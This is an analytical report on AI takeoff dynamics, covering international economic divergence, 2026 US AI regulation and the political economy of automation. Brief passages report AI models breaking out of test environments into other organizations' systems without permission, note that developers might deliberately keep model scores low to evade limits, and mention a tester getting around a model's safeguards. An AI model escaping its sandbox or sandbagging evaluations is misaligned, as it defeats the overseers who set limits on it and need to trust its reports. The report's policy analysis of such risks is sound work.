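| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

These are shares of model runs, not probabilities, and they depend strongly on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's parameters. He made the ranges wide because nobody knows the true values. He drew the parameter *a* uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. That group accounted for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The hardware moat produced another 80, and the development flywheel produced two.

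A hundredfold gap appeared in roughly 78 percent of the runs with an explosion and 5 percent of the runs without one. With all the other ranges unchanged, the overall figure would be about 13 percent if an explosion had a one-in-ten chance and about 70 percent if it had a nine-in-ten chance. The simulations are therefore most useful for showing how much the result depends on the research feedback loop.

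The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under control. It has no third countries, alliances or explicit trade in goods, so it cannot be used to test Davidson's point about trading blocs.

### Why early responses work better

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. *Full-stack denial* restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more infrastructure. *Ecosystem containment* limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented within the 20 years:

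| Response | Runs with an intelligence explosion | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma concludes that weak responses made early work better than strong ones made late, because the gap compounds. The model measures gaps in logarithms, so a gap that grows from tenfold to a hundredfold has doubled once. If the gap doubles in this sense every three years, it takes 8.2 years to grow from twofold to a hundredfold. A weak response that begins when the gap is twofold and stretches each doubling to four years would extend that to 10.9 years. A strong response that stretches each doubling to five years, but begins only when the gap is tenfold, would extend it to 10.2.

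This rule best fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where Sytsma found that strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time if it began early, about twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. In the other runs, a short delay made strong denial only slightly less effective. There was also more time to act, because the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 14.5 years, compared with 10 years in an explosion. But a follower might not know until late whether an intelligence explosion was under way.

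### Who gained from earlier inventions

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a historical reason to doubt that the country with the best AI will come out ahead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries get ahead by using a new technology widely, not by inventing it first. His theory covers *general-purpose technologies* such as electricity, which nearly every part of an economy could adopt, as he explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*.

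Ding reviews his main cases in a roundtable with four sets of critics, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Germany had the most celebrated chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States raised productivity more by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, but American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding argues that the winners succeeded because they trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to each industry, through teaching that ranged from the evening lectures of British mechanics' institutes to American computer science degrees.

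Ding writes about how technology spreads within a country, while Davidson's objection is about how it spreads between countries. If both are right, a country could invent the most powerful AI and still lose its lead to a rival that copied the AI and used it better. The past winners didn't keep their leads permanently either, since the United States overtook Britain.

The roundtable's critics doubt how much this helps with predictions. Daniel Drezner argues that people can identify general-purpose technologies only in retrospect, and that the technologies' effects take longer to arrive than any politician plans for. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States partly because it had far fewer people, but more because of its culture, including an unwillingness to reform its economy. He gives China a better chance because it has about four times the American population, so it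 could match American output with a quarter of the income per person. Ding replies that a great power needs efficiency as well as size, and that China's output is about 65 percent of America's, still below the 71 percent Japan reached at its peak.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise what seems to be the most serious doubt, which is whether AI could drive its own spread by replacing workers. If AI could do the engineering itself, a country would no longer need a generation of trained people to adapt it to each industry. The country would still need chips, electricity and permission, so countries would still adopt AI at different speeds, but for different reasons than in Ding's cases. Ding (2023) also limited his claim in testimony to the US Senate, saying that it was about long-run economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

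### Are countries already diverging?

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrial countries grew much richer than the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause another. The council advises the US president, and the paper promotes his policies as well as presenting data. It deliberately leaves out AGI, so it doesn't test Davidson's scenario.

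The United States has a large lead in money and chips. It had $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. It also had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, though the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the total. Private investment understates China's effort, because its public sector spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025. The gap in performance was much smaller. Seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and the one furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by only 11 months.

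None of the council's estimates for AI that replaces only some human work would give the United States half of world output. In the highest estimate, AI raises American output by 45 percent in ten years. Even if no other country gained anything, the American share would rise only from a quarter to about a third. Reaching half would require a kind of growth that the paper leaves out.

The poorest countries could fall much further behind even if the United States and China stayed level with each other. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent of generative AI use in 2024, partly because many people there lack electricity.

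American policy also works against Davidson's scenario in one respect. Outgrowing the world would require the United States to keep much of its best technology at home, but the council describes a strategy of global dominance through technology exports. Exports bring in revenue and make customers dependent on American suppliers, but they also give other countries machines to study and better tools for their own industries.

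### Could an authoritarian state build faster?

China might have an advantage if the contest depended on factories, power stations and robots. Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial buildout. Sytsma says China's record of building infrastructure and deploying technology at scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. A government that controls its companies might also find it easier to forbid sales that spread technology.

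An authoritarian state could force its people to consume less so that it could invest more. In Jones and Tonetti's model of a fully automated economy, raising investment from 20 to 40 percent of output would increase growth in the stock of machines from 3 to 11 percent a year. If two countries started with the same number of machines, the one investing 40 percent would have about 4.5 times as many as the other after 20 years.

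The advantage is far from certain, though. However much a country can spend, it cannot buy chips if nobody will sell them, and according to the council, Chinese developers train almost all their models on American hardware. Central government orders may also direct investment to the wrong places. Ding suggests that decentralized systems might be better at spreading general-purpose technologies because they respond faster when industries need new skills. Democracies can also invest on a huge scale when they feel threatened, as they have in major wars. The hardware moat, the route that best fits the case for China, led to a hundredfold gap in only 80 of Sytsma's 4,000 runs.

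### Fear of falling behind

Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. But a follower that believed his argument would have a strong reason to use force before it fell too far behind. Suppose that each side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of their combined output. In the example with k = 0.05, the follower's chance is 33 percent at the start and 8 percent in year 18. If its losses from a conflict would equal 15 percent of the prize, its expected gain from fighting at the start is 18 percent of the prize (33 minus 15), which is more than it can expect by waiting. The leader could offer more, such as a fifth of the future economy, but nothing would force the leader to keep that promise once it was 11 times larger.

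*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that superpowers will probably race for AI that gives them an overwhelming advantage unless they find a way to coordinate. RAND reaches a similar conclusion in a separate model of racing towards AGI. The dangers it lists include instability between great powers that escalates to conflict.

As long as a country can retaliate with nuclear weapons, economic size gives its rivals only limited power over it. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. Nuclear deterrence therefore weakens both Davidson's conclusion and the motive for a preventive war, whose damage could far outweigh either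 side's gains.

Davidson replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which would probably at some point let the leader destroy a rival's ability to retaliate. If so, the most dangerous time might be just before then, when the rival still had a working arsenal but expected to lose it. Sabotage is a less drastic option for both sides. One reader expected a leader with superintelligence to look for ways to slow down a rival that was six months behind, to avoid sharing power.

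Sytsma's advice to respond early could add to this pressure. A follower that waits for proof may be too late. But one that acts on every early lead will often act needlessly, since about half of his runs never reached a hundredfold gap, and many of those ended with the two sides level or nearly so. Sytsma warns against using his results to justify aggressive competition. Both responses he tested work by holding the leader back, but a follower could also respond early by building its own data centres or training its own engineers, which would threaten the leader much less.

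## How governments and domestic politics can change a takeoff

A government can influence a takeoff only through things it can act on, such as companies, building sites and chip shipments. It can change the speed of research by approving power stations or limiting how much compute developers use. It can delay the release of a finished model, or stop the model and the chips it depends on from spreading abroad. It can also change the number of developers by funding new ones or merging old ones, and make companies show outsiders what they are doing. These measures are all called AI regulation, but a measure that affects one of these things may not affect the others.

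### Why a rule on release can miss the research

Suppose a law requires a 90-day government review of each new model before its release. A developer finishes a model on January 1, starts using it for its own research that afternoon and starts selling it in April. The review delays sales by three months but doesn't delay the research. The developer doesn't need the chips it had set aside for the new model's customers until April, so it might use them for experiments and make slightly faster research progress than it would have without the law.

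The review could still slow research by reducing the developer's income, though mainly if a rival offers customers something better in the meantime. It could also prevent a lot of harm, since criminals can't easily misuse a model that hasn't been released. But it does little about a model that escapes from its developer, or about a research feedback loop that runs on *internal deployment*, a developer's use of its own unreleased models.

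To affect those, a government needs rules about training, internal use or what developers must report before release. The main measures of 2026 vary both in what they act on and in whether anyone has to obey them:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly acts on |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force, but voluntary for developers | Release |
| Export directive to Anthropic | Binding from June 12 to June 30, now ended | Release and spread abroad |
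| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Companies' internal checks, and what auditors can see |
| California's SB 53 | Law in force | What outsiders can see |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | What outsiders can see |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | What outsiders can see |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Proposals in Congress | Release |
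| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Release and the speed of research |
| China's AI export controls | Draft, with advance registration in the meantime | Spread abroad |

### The June order and the Anthropic ban

In May, the US Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier focus on rapid innovation. President Trump then postponed an executive order on voluntary reporting because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version on June 2.

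Under that order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies use a classified benchmark to test how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing of new models.

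A developer can ask about a model that is still under development, but it doesn't have to. The 30 days count back from a planned release, so a company that planned no release could use its model for research indefinitely without triggering the 30-day period. The threshold also depends entirely on cyber capabilities. A model that could automate AI research would probably be good at hacking too, but the agencies would assess only its hacking ability.

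Ten days later the government acted much more forcefully. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that on a Friday afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

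The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so outsiders had little information for judging the dispute.

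The legal basis was also uncertain. Export law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it had done before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the model itself, and Rozenshtein doubts that such use counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, apparently because of the same doubt. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also describes the regulations as a strained fit.

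On June 26 the department let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic added more safeguards (the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Access returned on July 1.

An interruption of under three weeks can hardly have changed the speed of takeoff, but it showed that the US government can take a frontier model off the market in an evening. It also showed that export law is poorly suited to governing internal deployment. As Anthropic described it, the directive covered foreign staff but not American staff, so American researchers could have kept using a model that the government considered a threat to national security while their foreign colleagues were locked out. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban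 could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

Critics with very different politics reached the same view of the episode. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote that the episode had begun to turn the voluntary framework into a licensing system that was voluntary "in name only". The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it the compulsory preclearance that the June order had ruled out, with even less process. Both seem right about the incentives, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight will hesitate to refuse a voluntary request. Lawfare reported in October that OpenAI had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

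### An accord with dates

On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor who checks them too
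- an independent committee of the board that receives the teams' and auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord covers training, so its terms apply even to models that a company never releases, which makes it broader than the June order. But it created no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

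*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before anyone outside it had completed an assessment of a single model.

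Even a finished audit would go to the company's own board. Directors may well act on a bad report, especially if they fear lawsuits, but the government and the public might never hear of it.

The government task force that oversees the Accord has mixed aims. It is under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and the administration also expects it to guard against excessive regulation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

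### State laws, federal bills and the calendar

The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also, normally every three months, send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The companies do the assessments themselves and the summaries are confidential, but the state learns something about models that nobody outside the company can use.

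New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, goes further on verification. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't start until 2028. All three laws mainly let outsiders see more of what developers do, and none sets a limit on how fast AI can be developed.

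More information could still change the speed of takeoff indirectly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slower pace only if each one finds out soon enough when the other has sped up. Published audits might help with this, but a confidential summary sent to California doesn't, because rivals never see it.

The reporting and audit intervals in these laws look long compared with the faster takeoff forecasts. In Gan's example of three racing developers, takeoff lasts 18 months. California would receive about six quarterly summaries in that time, and an annual audit might happen once. If takeoff lasted ten years instead, officials would have time to learn from several rounds of reports and amend the rules.

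Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in December that members had put forward three major proposals. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it could have the same gap as the imaginary 90-day review.

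The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to regulating AI research itself. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it on the day Gan's takeoff began, they would start only as the takeoff ended.

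A limit on capability growth would also be hard to enforce. METR found that reasonable analyses of Anthropic's progress gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. If the legal limit were twice the earlier rate, a regulator could conclude from the same test scores either that the company had broken the limit or that it was well below it. Developers might also deliberately keep their models' scores low. A limit on compute would be easier to measure, since chips and electricity use leave physical evidence, but it would miss progress that comes from better algorithms.

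Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Anthropic had been circulating a bill that would let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Neither is law, and they differ so much that it is hard to predict what rules a developer will face in two years.

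China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on October 16 to limit the spread of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne. The controls would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, but would not cover foreigners who use a model through a website or an app, or technology that is already public. American officials did almost the reverse in June, when they cut off foreigners' access to a model that had never left Anthropic's computers. China's approach would let foreigners keep using the models and therefore leave distillation (training another model on their outputs) possible, while the American approach blocks both.

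### Should the state build it?

A government could go beyond regulating developers and combine them into one national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* makes the best-known case for this. He expects the American government to bring the leading labs together under its direction, and prefers this to leaving superintelligence with private companies. His argument has four premises.

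Superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat an army of about the same size in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Five weeks of bombing came first, and the Iraqi troops were poorly trained, so technology doesn't fully explain the result. He thinks AI could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of a year or two would be decisive.

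China could catch up. It had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he considered its chips good enough, though more expensive. It would also need the best algorithms, but he thought Chinese spies could steal them because American laboratories were so badly protected.

A treaty wouldn't hold. Governments that understood the danger of superintelligence would also understand how much they could gain from it, and each would fear that the other was about to rush to build it.

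A lead therefore gives a country time for safety work. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, but one only two months ahead would lose its lead if it paused that long. A single national project could use the lead this way, but if several companies were competing, one that paused might fall behind a domestic rival.

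Current measurements cast doubt on the last premise. A six-month pause would use up nearly all of the seven-month average lead over China that Epoch AI measured, and would turn a four-month lead into a two-month deficit. Better security might lengthen the lead by stopping theft, but a government could require it of several companies without merging them.

The most serious objection is that such a project would give too much power to whoever ran it. Aschenbrenner himself describes how a dictator with superintelligence could use obedient robot soldiers and police to end the risk of coups and popular revolts. An elected president in charge of the only project would have the same tools, and the law would be the main thing stopping him from using them. Aschenbrenner trusts competition and the correction of errors, but a single project would weaken both.

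A secret government project would also remove people who can refuse the government's demands. According to the R Street Institute, Anthropic refused in February to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The refusal may have achieved little, since the government could still buy AI elsewhere, but it made the disagreement public and led to a court case. An official who objected to the same uses inside a secret project could resign, but might go to prison for publicly explaining why.

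A national project might also provoke the race it is meant to win. Like Davidson, Aschenbrenner thinks a large enough lead would let a country destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons. A Chinese official who believed him would have good reason to speed up China's own work, steal the technology or sabotage the project before it finished. He replies, in effect, that China will make an all-out effort anyway once it sees how much AI can do. That may be true, but a rival's peaceful intentions would be easier to believe if its AI came from several companies selling office software rather than one project run for national advantage.

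### What politics could do to a takeoff

Governments also have to respond to voters, interest groups and events. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht argues that forecasters of AI progress underestimate this. In 2025, when the American government strongly favoured rapid AI development, he warned that political support could collapse because of a change of majority, an accident, resistance from people whose jobs or profits are at risk, or general fear.

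Leicht expected trouble for the technology industry when the Democrats returned to power, because it had allied itself so openly with the Republicans. He was right that political support was unstable, but in 2026 it shifted without a change of president. Within a few months, the same administration promoted rapid development, began testing models, disavowed licensing, pulled two models from the market, put them back and asked companies to police themselves. For a developer planning a data centre that will take years to pay for itself, such unpredictability may be almost as bad as consistent opposition.

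Accidents have so far had mild political effects. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. The Accord then included a commitment to stop models from doing this. That response is much weaker than Leicht feared, though nobody died in these accidents.

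### Reactors

Leicht uses nuclear power as a model for how a serious accident could affect AI development. In the mid-1950s, nuclear power looked like the energy source of the future. Growth stalled in the United States after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the Soviet Union became more cautious after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Both countries had strong military and economic reasons to want the technology, yet politics held it back.

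American orders for new reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity slowed and building costs rose. The accident made a recovery harder, but reactors already under construction continued to open, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11 percent in 1979 to 19 percent in 1990. By then France, which had little coal or oil and a government committed to nuclear power, was getting about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors.

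This suggests that an accident sets a technology back most when the technology is already expensive and has good substitutes. An American utility that gave up on a reactor could burn coal. A company that gave up on AI would have to hire people again, which would be possible now but harder after a decade of reorganizing its work around AI. An accident early in a takeoff might therefore have more effect than the same accident later.

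A disaster may be even less likely to stop dangerous research when the military is doing it. The US Navy kept building nuclear-powered submarines after Three Mile Island. If AI followed the same pattern, an accident could drive chatbots out of hospitals and schools while secret national security research continued. That would slow economic takeoff but might not slow capability takeoff.

### Longshoremen

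Leicht uses American ports as an example of incumbents resisting automation. In 2024 there briefly seemed to be a way to automate more of them, which would have cut costs and matched what rival countries had done, but the dockworkers' union blocked it. He expects AI to put a larger, richer and more visible group of workers in the dockworkers' position, including well-paid office workers.

The longshoremen's strength came mainly from their control of the ports and their ability to act together, rather than from their numbers. In October 2024, about 45,000 of them shut down the ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and a large part of American trade had no other way in. They belonged to one union and could all stop work on the same morning, but only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to any union. If a thousand accountants went on strike because their firm was using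 AI, the firm might respond by using more of it.

Office workers would have to use methods other than strikes. Doctors and lawyers have licensing bodies that can reserve tasks for humans, and other office workers are numerous enough to decide elections. These methods work more slowly than a strike, but they can protect a job for decades. They would mostly affect the adoption of AI, and so the economic side of a takeoff. No profession could probably stop an AI company from automating its own researchers, because the company benefits and the researchers might approve.

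Incumbents at ports have also accepted change. In 1960, West Coast longshoremen agreed to let employers bring in machinery in return for about $5 million a year for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach are now heavily automated. This supports Leicht's advice that "AI diffusion is not something you can just do to people" and that those who lose should get more than a promise of general prosperity. A similar deal would be harder to make for AI, because West Coast employers knew who the losers were and how much the machines would save, and nobody yet knows either about AI.

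### Voters and data centres

Leicht expects fear to spread well beyond people who lose their jobs, because trust in both governments and technology companies is low. Americans were already uneasy before the events of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only one in ten was more excited than concerned. Such polls don't show how many people would change their vote over AI. But by December 2026 Sanders was telling the Senate that AI was a national emergency, which suggests that at least one experienced politician thought the issue could win votes.

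Data centres use a lot of electricity, land and sometimes water, so residents can object to them at planning meetings even if they have no opinion about superintelligence. Data Center Watch estimated in early 2025 that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects, with most of them delayed. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump backed rapid construction at the signing of the Accord despite communities' concerns, and promised that technology companies would benefit the areas where they built.

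This opposition could affect a capability takeoff more than a rule on release would, because it affects the supply of compute. In the earlier example in which research needs both labour and experiments, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of software. Local campaigns are unlikely to slow compute that much, since a company that loses in one county can apply in another. But they could add months to each project, raise what developers pay to win local support, and push construction to countries where residents have less say.

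Local campaigns against data centres are also an imprecise way to make AI safer. A county that rejects a data centre slows hospitals' use of AI as well as the most dangerous research, and a developer short of chips can continue that research by limiting its customers' use instead. A national limit on the compute used for frontier training would be more precise, but counties can't impose one.

### Protecting incumbents, or driving work abroad

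Opponents of AI rules often argue that the rules protect the largest companies. Some compliance costs are the same for companies of any size. If an audit and its support staff cost $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but 0.1 percent for one with $10 billion. The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as New York does by applying its rules only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This helps newcomers, but a revenue threshold would also exempt a small, secretive laboratory with rich investors and no customers, which might be the kind that outsiders most need to see.

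Officials' discretion may threaten competition more than paperwork does. The government reportedly had no plans to apply the June restrictions to other models with similar cyber capabilities. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* objects that imposing controls on particular models after the fact centralizes power over advanced computing. If officials can switch off one company's product and leave its rival's on sale, companies will compete for the officials' favour. Clear standards that apply to everyone would reduce this risk, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write them. A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

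The other common objection is that rules push AI work abroad. After the June ban, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggests that foreign customers might hear the message "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." A German bank that lost its AI system overnight would reasonably consider an open-weight Chinese model, which might be a few months behind but which no government could switch off remotely. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes the related complaint that the repeated reversals left other countries unsure of American policy.

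A frontier developer would find it harder to leave than its customers would, however, because it needs enormous data centres, thousands of specialists and a government that will let it buy chips, and few countries can offer all three. Small start-ups and individual researchers could move much more easily, and a rule that stopped foreign staff from using their employer's best model would give those employees a strong reason to leave.

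How easily a company can escape a rule also depends on whether the rule restricts release or research. A developer can't escape a rule on release by moving abroad, because the rule can apply to anyone who sells in the country, but it can by keeping the model for internal use. A limit on research covers models that the developer never releases, but the developer can avoid it by moving abroad unless other governments adopt it too or the country that sets it controls the supply of chips.

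## Who holds power when machines do most of the work

AI rules protect people only if governments want to protect them. Governments have moral reasons to want this, and also practical ones, because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If machines did most of the work, those practical reasons would weaken, and people's safety would depend much more on who controlled the machines.

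A *unipolar* outcome leaves one actor with the final say over the world's most important decisions. The actor could be a country that has outgrown the rest, a company, a small group of people or an AI system. In a *multipolar* outcome, several actors have comparable power and none can overrule the others. A multipolar outcome has the advantage that rivals can restrain one another and people can leave a bad ruler for a better one. But competition can also push every actor into choices that none would make otherwise, such as cutting corners on safety.

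### Why states and firms serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI improves gradually and no AI system plots against us. It distinguishes *explicit* influence, which people use when they vote, strike or boycott a company, from *implicit* influence, which they have because others need them. For example, firms pay wages to get workers, and workers spend the money on things they want, so the economy mostly produces what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence matters more, and that we underrate it because we have never seen a society without it.

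Their argument depends on five premises:

1. States and firms serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and consent.
2. AI can replace people in nearly every role, which ends that need.
3. Competition rewards whoever hands over the most to AI.
4. When one institution stops serving people, it becomes harder to keep the others in line.
5. The loss of influence could be permanent.

Good historical evidence supports the idea that people fare better when those in power need them. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, and both countries became democracies about two generations later. But being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work or go elsewhere. Plantation owners also needed workers, and they used slavery to get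 them.

AI would end the need for people only if automation were almost complete. In the earlier economy with two equally weighted tasks, making one task ten times as productive leaves 91 percent of spending on the other. If people did that other task, they would be in a stronger position than before. Similarly, in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during automation and then collapse shortly before it is complete, so workers might have more bargaining power than ever until shortly before they lose it.

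Competition could spread automation even if most managers disliked it. Suppose half of a market belongs to firms that have a person check every important decision, and the other firms' sales grow 10 percent a year faster because they leave those decisions to AI. After 20 years, the firms that kept human checks would have 13 percent of the market, even if no firm had changed its policy. A law could make every firm keep people in charge, but countries would then face the same pressure from each other. This pressure is the main reason to doubt that a shared takeoff would be better for people. An actor without rivals could keep people in charge without being outcompeted, although nothing would force it to.

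Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who once funded their government through taxes would depend on it for income, which would give it power over them.

Whether the loss is permanent is the hardest part to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so depending on machines isn't enough. People could also lose influence while getting richer. Suppose output grows twentyfold while the share that people control falls from nearly all of it to a tenth. They could buy twice as much as before. But if AI-run firms made land and energy five times as expensive relative to people's other purchases, people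 could afford only 40 percent as much land and energy as before.

### Labour's share of income

In 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up roughly half of American gross domestic income, which is low compared with recent decades. (Kulveit and colleagues give a historical figure of about 60 percent, but measures like theirs usually count some of what self-employed people earn.)

Their argument predicts a falling share, so this is slight evidence for it. But we can't infer the cause from the figure. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) notes that workers' share had reached its lowest level since the Great Depression before firms used AI widely. Almost all American businesses also said AI had not changed how many people they employed. Gross income includes depreciation, so if companies buy more chips that wear out in a few years, workers' share can fall without the owners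 getting any richer.

The figure also doesn't measure political influence. Some of the income from capital goes to retired workers through their pensions, and a voter whose pay falls still has one vote. A stable share wouldn't be very reassuring if wages can hold up until automation is nearly complete. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes.

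### Oil states as a test

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most of them depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might become similarly independent of its people.

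*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments give citizens free health care and many public jobs. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, much as machines might elsewhere. The citizens live well but have little say in government. These states are therefore much better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would become poor.

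Citizens don't always lose influence when their country gets rich from oil. Norway was already an established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. Political scientists disagree about how far oil causes autocracy, since many oil states were autocratic before they found it. If the order of events matters, a country with strong institutions before an AI takeoff has a better chance of keeping them.

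But oil revenue replaces only taxes. Even the richest oil state needs soldiers and police officers, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. AI could replace the soldiers and police as well, and no existing state has been in that position.

### Votes, shares and advisers

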